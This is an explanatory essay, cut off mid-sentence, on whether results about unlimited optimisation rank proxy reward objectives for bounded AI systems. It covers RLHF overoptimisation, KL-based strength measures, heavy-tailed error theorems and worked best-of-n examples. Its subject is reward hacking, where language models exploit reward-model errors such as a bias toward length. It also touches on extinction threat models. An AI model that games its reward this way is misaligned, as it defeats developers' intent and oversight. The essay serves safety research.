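# Do results about unlimited optimisation tell us which proxy objectives are safer for bounded AI systems?

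## Proxies, optimisation strength and two ways of ranking

In machine learning, a proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers train a system to increase because they have no direct measure of what they want. A school that judges its teaching by exam marks also relies on a proxy, and marks can go up while learning does not. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now usually quote this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, added that the size of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

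Several theorems describe what happens to a proxy under unlimited optimisation. No developer optimises without limit, and researchers disagree about whether developers can still use the theorems to determine which proxies are safer.

### A language model and its preference score

Suppose a developer wants a language model to give helpful and correct answers. The true reward is a number for how helpful and correct an answer is, but nobody can measure it directly. So the developer asks annotators many thousands of times which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer a higher score the more likely an annotator would have been to pick it. This learned preference score is the proxy. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers,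 receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. The reference policy is the language model before anyone optimised it against the proxy.

The reward model learned from a limited number of fallible judgements, so it is wrong about some answers. Length is the standard example. If annotators mostly preferred longer answers because those contained more information, the reward model may give credit for length itself, and the language model then learns to pad its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions very long answers of this kind in its experiments.

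*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that true reward is an idealisation, and that in practice researchers approximate it with independent tests or expert review, which have faults of their own. Gao and his co-authors avoided this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and defining its scores as the true reward. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models. It can also score any answer easily, so experimenters can track true reward while optimising the proxy.

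### Four measures of optimisation strength

The usual measure of how far optimisation has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y drawn from π of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

To calculate the KL divergence, we draw answers from the optimised model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the reference policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. If there are many prompts, we average over those too. The result is measured in nats. An untouched model has a divergence of 0. A model that used to give two answers equally often and now always gives the first has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

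KL divergence measures the size of a shift in a distribution but not its direction. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. A shift of 0.28 nats towards a different output lowers the probability of the overrated output from one third to 0.15, while a shift of only 0.013 nats towards the overrated output raises it to 0.40.

A second measure comes from best-of-n, which involves no training at all: draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Here n itself is the strength. For years papers converted n into nats with a formula that they took to be exact, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound:

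KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 the bound is 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.91. Tenfold more samples add at most about 2.3 nats, so reaching a large divergence with best-of-n takes very many samples. The bound is close to the true divergence when every answer is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. But it can also be far too high. In the two-answer model above, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as n increases.

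The third measure is the weight λ in the objective

maximise λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, read as "optimization pressure". The solution has a simple form: multiply each answer's reference probability by e raised to λ times its score, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0 nothing changes. As λ grows, probability piles up on the answers with the highest scores. Many papers put the weight on the KL term instead and call it β, in which case a small number means strong optimisation. One trap here is that λ has no meaning apart from the units of the proxy, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Two reward models trained with equal λ have therefore met equal pressure only if someone has first put their scores on a common scale. Best-of-n uses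 nothing but the order of the scores and escapes this problem.

Training time is the fourth measure, and the one developers control most directly. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when they applied no penalty. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, and they warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods. A claim that one proxy is safer than another "at the same strength" therefore needs to specify both the measure of strength and the optimisation method.

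### The usual curve

True reward typically rises, peaks and then falls as any of these measures increases, while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure such curves carefully. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write that gold reward at first grows like the square root of the KL budget, then declines beyond some budget K*, which depends on how much preference data went into the proxy. Over-optimisation is the range of strengths in which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. A model can be well inside that range and still give better answers than the reference policy.

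Not every proxy produces this curve. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm at any strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and some related methods, the curve of true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

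*Better Call Reward* (2026) may contain an example of decline from the start. Between steps 15 and 45 of training a legal-reasoning model, proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45. The logged KL divergence was below 0.01 at all three steps. However, there were only 84 questions, so the fall was from 42 right answers to 28, and these measurements would not show an improvement before step 15.

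### What a ranking of proxies compares

Another of Wahi's examples is small enough to compute by hand. A model gives one of five answers, with these probabilities and true rewards:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
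| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A is roughly right about the common answers and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Score B is right about nearly everything, but it makes one large error, on the most common answer, which is worthless. We can add a third proxy that is not in Wahi's paper, a flat score that rates all five answers the same, so best-of-n picks at random and leaves the model unchanged. Best-of-n gives the following expected true rewards.

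| n | Score A | Score B | Flat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.179 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.680 | 0.003 | 0.309 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.000 | 0.309 |
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.000 | 0.309 |
| 1,000 | 0.102 | 0.000 | 0.309 |
| no limit | 0.100 | 0 | 0.309 |

The ordering in the limit ranks proxies by the true reward they yield as optimisation strength grows without bound. Here the flat score comes first, then A, then B. The ordering at a given strength ranks them by the true reward they yield at that finite strength. At n = 8, A comes first, then the flat score, then B. The crossover point is the strength at which two proxies change places. For A and the flat score, it lies between 86 and 87 samples. A and B never cross, because A is better at every n above 1.

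Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, distinguish two kinds of claim about extreme optimisation. The "weak" version of their hypothesis is only that harm comes in the limit. A "quantitative" version would estimate how much optimisation causes the harm, and how that amount varies with the goal. A developer could know that the weak version is true and still have no idea whether the dangerous amount of optimisation is near or out of reach.

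When someone calls one proxy safer than another, they may be comparing any of three things:

- the true reward that each yields at a given strength;
- the strength at which harm begins;
- the worst outcome that each can lead to.

The flat score and score A show how much these rankings can differ. At n = 8, score A does much better than the flat score, but only score A ever does harm, and its worst outcome is lower. "Harm begins" is also ambiguous. Khalaf and colleagues define a "hacking threshold" as the strength past which true reward declines, which for score A is n = 8. A developer who cares only about whether the outcome is worse than with no optimisation would put the threshold at n = 87. The size of a proxy's largest error doesn't settle any of these comparisons. Wahi notes that the largest possible overestimate is 0.9 for both A and B, yet their curves have almost nothing in common.

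### Two positions, and four kinds of bound

One view is that proxies should be ranked for safety by how they perform under unlimited optimisation. Systems keep getting better at finding whatever a score overrates, so a proxy that fails in that limit is unsafe even if it looks fine today. *Lecture 9* of the online textbook RLHF Book states the worry behind this view as a slogan: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it."

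On the other view, proxies should be ranked by how safe they are at the optimisation strength a system actually reaches. Real systems are bounded, and the safer of two proxies within those bounds may be the less safe one under stronger optimisation. A ranking based on unlimited optimisation, which no system comes near, can then be wrong for real systems.

Marklund and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, a capable enough agent causes catastrophe with virtually any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They also prove that, for some proxy and some suitably small λ, the agent does better than it could without any information about what its designers want.

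Those who hold the second view appeal to four kinds of bound. The first is a limit on the KL divergence, which the developer either subtracts from the reward as a penalty, as in the objective above, or caps. Both are forms of regularisation, which means any method that keeps the optimised model near the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the purpose is to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors are hopefully small.

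The second, early stopping, means ending training before true reward has fallen too far. It can have much the same effect as a penalty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, and adding a penalty made it stop moving sooner.

A system may also accept any answer whose score clears a threshold, instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. The higher the threshold, the stronger the optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a model of a "satisficing" agent, one that picks at random among acceptable actions. Such an agent can still move some distance from where it started. A model that picks at random from the best-scoring thousandth of its answers has moved log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is further than best-of-1,000 can move it.

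The last bound is limited capability, as a system may be unable to find the answers that its proxy overrates most. Marklund and colleagues count penalties and early stopping as deliberate ways of constraining capability, but when a model just lacks the ability, nobody has set the bound or knows exactly where it lies. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and advised caution in extrapolating their curves to models that can.

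## Theorems about unlimited optimisation

Most of the theorems about unlimited optimisation start from the same equation:

proxy reward = true reward + error

An output's error is the amount by which the proxy overrates it. The errors of outputs drawn from the reference policy form a distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove results that depend on this distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly large overestimates become rare.

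The error's distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a, e^(at) × P(error > t) grows without bound as t increases. This means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A power law such as P(error > t) = 1/t² is heavy-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed. The exponential distribution is also light-tailed, but only barely, and is an awkward case.

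### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no drift

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns only probability distributions. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε. One can construct it by choosing a high threshold t, raising the probability of exceeding t to c/t for some constant c, and scaling down the probability of everything else to compensate. Values above t average more than t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of exceeding t increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

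Suppose that P(error > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. An error above 10,000 then has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Raising that probability to 0.001 costs

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × log(0.999 / (1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.0105 nats

Errors above 10,000 average 20,000 under this distribution, so the mean error goes up by about 20. Higher thresholds offer an even better bargain:

| Error threshold | Probability before | Probability after | Cost in nats | Rise in mean error |
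|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.0105 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0017 | 200 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0002 | 2,000 |

If the error is exponential with mean 1, an error above 18.4 has probability 10⁻⁸. Raising that probability to 0.001 takes the same 0.0105 nats but adds only about 0.018 to the mean error.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of every text whose reward exceeds the threshold by the same factor, then work out the token-by-token probabilities that produce this distribution. So if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can get as much proxy reward as you like while staying as close to the reference policy as you like.

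True reward hardly changes, because by Theorem 2 the mean of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the KL divergence is tiny. In the first row of the table, only a thousandth of the probability has shifted, so a true reward between 0 and 1 can rise or fall by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but they prove something milder, that the optimisation achieves nothing. In this limit, a proxy with heavy-tailed error yields the same true reward as a flat score.

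### Light-tailed error, and selection above a threshold

Theorem 4 describes the hopeful case. If true reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward of the optimal policy under a KL penalty grows without bound as the weight λ on the proxy grows. The printed theorem omits the independence condition, but the paper's discussion makes clear that the result needs it.

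Theorems 5 and 6 show the same split between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error when a system accepts any output that scores above a rising threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the accepted outputs falls back to that of the reference policy. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, the average true reward of the accepted outputs rises without limit. Both theorems assume that the error and the true reward are independent.

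For example, if the threshold is 10, an output with true reward 1 needs an error above 9 to pass, while an output with true reward 0 needs an error above 10. With standard normal error, the better output is about 15,000 times more likely to pass, and its advantage grows as the threshold rises. With the 1/t² tail, it is only 1.23 times more likely to pass, and this ratio falls to 1.002 at a threshold of 1,000. Nearly everything that passes then does so because of a huge error, so selection hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

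These theorems take different kinds of limit. In some, λ or a threshold grows, and KL divergence grows with it. In Theorems 1 and 3, proxy reward goes to infinity while KL divergence goes to zero. The objection that real systems never drift far from the reference policy therefore applies to the limits with growing divergence, but not to Theorems 1 and 3. Capping KL divergence at 0.01 nats would not exclude the policies in the lower two rows of the table. Penalising it doesn't help either, because under heavy-tailed error the penalised objective has no maximum for any λ above zero.

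A different penalty might help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of their average, so a huge ratio on a rare output adds far more to the penalty. The Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats for the first row of the table and 13.8 for the last, so the penalty now rises with the threshold. The paper's guarantee of finite proxy reward covers many tails heavier than the exponential, but not power laws like the one used here.

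### Measured tails

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case real reward models fall into. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

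Kwa and colleagues also searched for adversarial inputs that Starling would overrate, because random sampling provides little evidence about events as rare as those in the table above. The highest-scoring input they found scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for ordinary outputs, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e^−1340. A policy that used this input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 in reward. With the same divergence, a developer could instead keep only the best of every 630,000 outputs. They concluded that these reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, but noted that a stronger search might find something worse.

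That result is now dated, and newer measurements are patchy. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) presents 5,000 reward samples for each of two examples. In both, the upper tail is close to that of a truncated normal distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and model, and found that best-of-n accuracy depended critically on the tails of the scores as well as on the chance of drawing a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed and on rewards under adversarial attack.

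*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns of false positives in this kind of measurement. The usual estimate of tail shape, ξ, is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of samples above the chosen cut-off. If we take the top 1% of 16,000 samples, n is 160 and the standard error near ξ = 0 is about 0.08. A power law as steep as 1/t¹⁰ has ξ = 0.1, so with a sample of this size we could not reliably distinguish it from an exponential.

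"Heavy-tailed" also means different things in different papers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. A reward model could be heavy-tailed in this sense without having any extreme errors.

### What the tail theorems leave open

Strictly speaking, no language model has heavy-tailed error, because a model with a finite context window can write only finitely many texts, so the error has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. How far the theorem applies therefore depends on how large the error can get. For example, no policy can gain 2,000 from errors if no error exceeds 100.

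Developers can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by clipping the reward, but clipping can introduce its own error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with clipped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

Training may also never find the bad policies, which are one family of high-scoring policies among many. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow during training, which leaves room for true reward to grow too. The researchers are less optimistic when a developer holds KL at a fixed target. A model might be able to adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Exploiting larger errors uses up KL, so to stay at the target the model has to exploit errors less often or let quality slip. Once proxy reward is large, the model loses less by letting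 quality slip.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline under optimisation, but Kwa and colleagues found light tails. Light tails and independence together should have prevented the decline. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward explains it, though they acknowledge that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails.

The paper also gives an example to show how little dependence between error and true reward is enough to cause failure. True reward is standard normal. Error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward, and its error is light-tailed. But as the threshold rises, the outputs that pass are almost all mediocre ones with large errors. The paper gives the limit of average true reward as 0. The correct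 limit is 1, because selection still favours the top of the interval from −1 to 1. The example still shows a failure, because average true reward would grow without bound if error were independent of it.

### Useless, harmful and infinitely harmful proxies

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same equation but study how the correlation between proxy and true reward changes when they keep only the top fraction α of options by proxy reward and shrink α. They call the result the weak form of Goodhart's law if the correlation goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and the strong form if it becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm. They assume independence in all but one of their theorems.

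Their results depend on both tails:

- If true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and error is exponential, true reward rises and then stays level. The level depends on the mean error: it is about 0.90 for a mean error of 0.1 and 0.58 for a mean error of 1, compared with 0.50 for no optimisation.
- If true reward and error are both normal, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly, while true reward keeps rising. When the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the true reward's, the correlation remains substantial until α is around e⁻⁵⁰.
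- If true reward is uniform and error follows a power law, true reward rises, then falls back to its unoptimised average.
- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail wins. The correlation tends to 1 if true reward has the heavier tail and becomes negative if error does.

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues has a gap when error is exponential. Suppose that error is exponential with mean 1 and true reward is standard normal, so both are light-tailed. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then has an average true reward of λ, but only for λ below 1. As λ approaches 1, the mean error goes to infinity, and for λ of 1 or more the objective has no maximum. Average true reward therefore never exceeds 1. The theorem must assume that the tail of the error falls off faster than an exponential, as Theorem 6 already does.

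When the true value and the error both follow power laws, heavy-tailed error does not always make a proxy fail. A proxy for something like company profits, where a few companies earn far more than the rest, could have heavy-tailed error and still become a better guide as selection gets stronger.

To avoid harm when the true reward is bounded and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is the initial correlation between proxy and true reward. Even with ρ = 0.99, this means keeping the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in their example with two power laws, the rule would put the start of harm at one option in 256, while the correlation turned clearly negative only at around one in 4 million. Two proxies in the strong class can therefore fail at very different strengths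 of optimisation.

Their one theorem that doesn't assume error is independent of true reward has the worst outcome of any discussed here. They construct a proxy whose error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail for worse options. As selection tightens, true reward goes to minus infinity. In the limit, this proxy ranks below a flat score, whereas proxies with independent heavy-tailed error tie with it.

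They also simulated a recommendation system that learns from users' stated preferences. The proxy underestimated how far past recommendations shape what users say they want. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, proxy and true reward had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy reward had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward among the candidates was 56,539. They do not treat this toy model as strong evidence about real systems.

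### When error depends on true reward

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and study two cases. They add a "benign" class, in which the correlation between proxy and true reward vanishes but true reward still goes to its maximum.

In the first case, true reward and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. As the threshold m rises, the average true reward of the selected options approaches

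m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, this is 0.8m when c = 0, 0.68m when c = 0.4, and 1.33m when c = −0.4. The covariance changes the rate but not the direction, and the paper concludes that for light tails, dependence does not change the kind of Goodhart effect.

However, they assume that true reward varies more than error. If it doesn't, average true reward can fall without limit as the threshold rises. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, their formula gives an average true reward of −0.25m. Light tails therefore don't guarantee safety when error is large and concentrated on bad outputs.

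In the second case, true reward is exponentially distributed and error follows a power law, with the largest errors on the worst options. Average true reward falls to zero, its minimum, as the threshold m rises. Oddly, a lighter error tail gives a lower true reward at any given high threshold. Average true reward falls like 1/m² if the error tail is 1/t², and like 1/m⁴ if the tail is 1/t⁴.

The apparent reversal of the usual ordering depends on using the threshold to measure optimisation strength. A threshold of 10 admits about one option in 100 with the 1/t² tail, and about one in 10,000 with the 1/t⁴ tail. At equal KL divergence, both proxies keep the same fraction of options. Average true reward roughly equals that fraction whatever the exponent, so the difference between the proxies disappears.

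### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with several attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on a limited resource. The proxy's error comes from rewarding some of the attributes and ignoring the rest, whereas some other theorems describe error as a random quantity.

An optimiser can then raise the proxy by taking resources away from whatever the proxy ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process converges, the omitted attributes end at their lowest possible values, which might still be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the outcome is disastrous: pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. When this holds, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising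 any incomplete proxy eventually drives true reward below any given level. The condition is also necessary. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy it, given some technical assumptions.

One of their examples is a content recommendation platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True reward is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, so true reward is 16. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the optimiser shifts resources to these two. If it treats the attributes in each pair equally, true reward rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

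Now let the proxy be diversity plus well-being. True reward falls from the start and again ends at 14.1. If no attribute can go below zero, all six possible pairs end there. Ranking the pairs by true reward in the limit therefore ties them, although revenue plus engagement is a better proxy than diversity plus well-being for a while.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a theorem about this too. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true reward per unit of resource spent on it. At the starting point, it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity. If a proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes and the optimiser wastes nothing, then close enough to the starting point every gain in proxy reward is also a gain in true reward. Without the assumption about waste there is no such guarantee, because an optimiser could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue.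 So the same model ranks proxies near the starting point and fails to rank them in the limit. (The bound that Marklund and colleagues place on how fully designers must specify an objective has a related subject.)

### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when increasing a proxy reward can never decrease the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies, one policy scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable.

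In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean a given room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time then has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, while cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1.

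Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies the same. This remains true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

More unhackable proxies are possible when the set of policies is finite. Under the paper's second theorem, such a set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither flat nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. Rewards are a linear function of these counts. If the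 counts of all the policies lie on a single line, any reward function rises along the line, falls along it or stays constant. Two functions that are not constant must then rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders, so no proxy can be partly accurate. The corrected theorem therefore requires that the counts do not lie on a single line, which rules out any set of only two policies.

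Skalse and colleagues' theorem is about pairs of policies, regardless of whether or in what order an optimiser would reach them, so it doesn't describe what happens in the limit of optimisation. They point out that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition counts harmless disagreements, such as a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward that training would never discover. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that strong optimisation of a proxy must end badly. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work study when hackable proxies are safe under limited optimisation.

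*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a graded version for a related problem, in which a system plans with a slightly wrong model of how the world responds. A disagreement between the model and the real world counts only if one policy is better by more than ε under the model and the other is better by more than ε in the real world. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, ε = 1 and a model whose predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.01, no such disagreement is possible over an effective planning horizon of up to 11 steps.

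### How finely the theorems rank proxies

Most of these orderings are coarse. Scores A and B from the earlier five-answer example are both hackable by the standard of Skalse and colleagues, although A does far better under best-of-8. The theorems about tails do not distinguish them either, because a proxy with only five possible errors cannot have a heavy tail.

Ties are also common among proxies that do well in the limit. For example, if true reward is standard normal and two proxies have independent normal errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3, both give unlimited true reward in the limit under a KL penalty. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, however, the more accurate proxy yields a true reward of 3.16 and the other yields 1.41.

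Some results rank proxies within a class. The exponential case of El-Mhamdi and Hoang ranks them by mean error, even in the limit. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives how fast best-of-n approaches its limit. If the error is normal and the true reward has a maximum, with a smooth enough distribution near it, the shortfall from that maximum shrinks in proportion to σ/√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. Halving σ therefore halves the shortfall at large n, although both proxies have the same limit. If the error instead follows a power law, with P(error > t) falling like 1/t^ν, the gain from best-of-n peaks and then shrinks like 1/n^(1/ν), so it shrinks faster when the tail is heavier.

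When there are finitely many outputs, the ordering of proxies in the limit can be arbitrarily fine. As with scores A and B, each proxy's place depends on the true reward of its highest-scoring output. To work out this ordering for a language model, a developer would need to find, for each proxy, the highest-scoring text the model could write and know its true reward.

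## What a limit implies at finite strength, with a worked example

With only 16 samples, best-of-n will often miss the highest-scoring output, which determines how a proxy ranks under unlimited optimisation. A ranking that is correct in that limit could therefore be wrong for every system that people actually run.

### The order of the quantifiers

Kovarik and colleagues study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and they warn against reading it as a prediction about future systems. The hypothesis has this form:

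for every misspecified goal, there is a strength at which pursuing it is dangerous.

It is easy to mistake this for a stronger claim:

there is a strength at which pursuing any misspecified goal is dangerous.

Under the first claim, each goal has its own threshold, and these thresholds can be arbitrarily far apart, whereas the second claim sets one threshold for all goals. In the five-answer example, if "dangerous" means worse than no optimisation, score B is dangerous from 2 samples onward and score A from 87, so both are dangerous from 87 samples onward.

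For a finite list of proxies, the second claim follows from the first if a proxy that has become dangerous stays dangerous as optimisation increases, because we can take the largest threshold on the list. (An infinite list may not have a largest threshold.) But the largest threshold belongs to the proxy that takes the most optimisation to become dangerous, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what happens at 8 samples and needs the quantitative version, with a threshold for each proxy.

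The first claim is compatible with any ordering at a given finite strength. Suppose the reference policy produces some output with a tiny probability q, and we change only that output's proxy score, making it the highest. Best-of-n then selects a different output only if the rare one is among the n draws, which has a probability of at most nq. If n is 1,000 and q is one in a billion, expected true reward changes by at most a millionth of the difference in true reward between the best and worst possible outputs. As n grows without limit, however, expected true reward approaches the true reward of the rare output. A language model can write a vast number of very improbable texts, some good and some terrible. By choosing a different text for each proxy, we could give a set of proxies almost any ordering in the limit without noticeably changing how they compare at 1,000 samples.

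People who rank proxies at finite strength can make a similar mistake. Marklund and colleagues show that some proxy helps if optimisation is weak enough, a result they call "Goldilocks' law". This doesn't imply that a particular proxy would help, or that a particular constraint is tight enough.

### Four outputs and two proxies

Suppose a model can produce four outputs, where m is useless, k is acceptable, g is good and b is harmful. Two proxies, C and D, rank them differently.

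| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Rank under C | Rank under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.800 | 0 | 4th | 3rd |
| k | 0.150 | 0.4 | 3rd | 1st |
| g | 0.049 | 1 | 2nd | 2nd |
| b | 0.001 | −2 | 1st | 4th |

Proxy C ranks the three common outputs correctly but puts the harmful output above all of them. Proxy D gives the harmful output a low score but ranks the acceptable output above the good one.

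Best-of-n picks an output if no draw scores higher and at least one draw equals it. Under C, for example, the probability of picking g is 0.999ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ, the chance that no draw is b minus the chance that every draw is m or k. If we weight each output's true reward by its probability, we get

C: 3 × 0.999ⁿ − 0.6 × 0.95ⁿ − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ − 2

D: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.85ⁿ − 0.801ⁿ − 2 × 0.001ⁿ

| n | True reward under C | True reward under D | Chance that C picks b |
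|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.677 | 0.416 | 0.016 |
| 64 | 0.791 | 0.400 | 0.062 |
| 256 | 0.322 | 0.400 | 0.226 |
| 1,000 | −0.897 | 0.400 | 0.632 |
| no limit | −2 | 0.400 | 1 |

D is ahead of C by 2.4 in the limit, but C is ahead at every n from 2 to 223 and yields almost twice as much true reward at n = 64. The ordering in the limit is therefore the wrong guide for anyone who draws fewer than 224 samples.

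C's true reward peaks at 0.808 when n = 46. It falls below D's at n = 224 and below the unoptimised model's at n = 354. Between 46 and 223 samples, C is over-optimised but still the better proxy.

### How far away the crossover is

Past about 100 samples, D almost always picks k, and C almost always picks g or b. C's true reward is then about 1 − 3 × (chance of picking b), which equals D's 0.4 when that chance is 0.2. If q is the reference probability of b, the crossover is where

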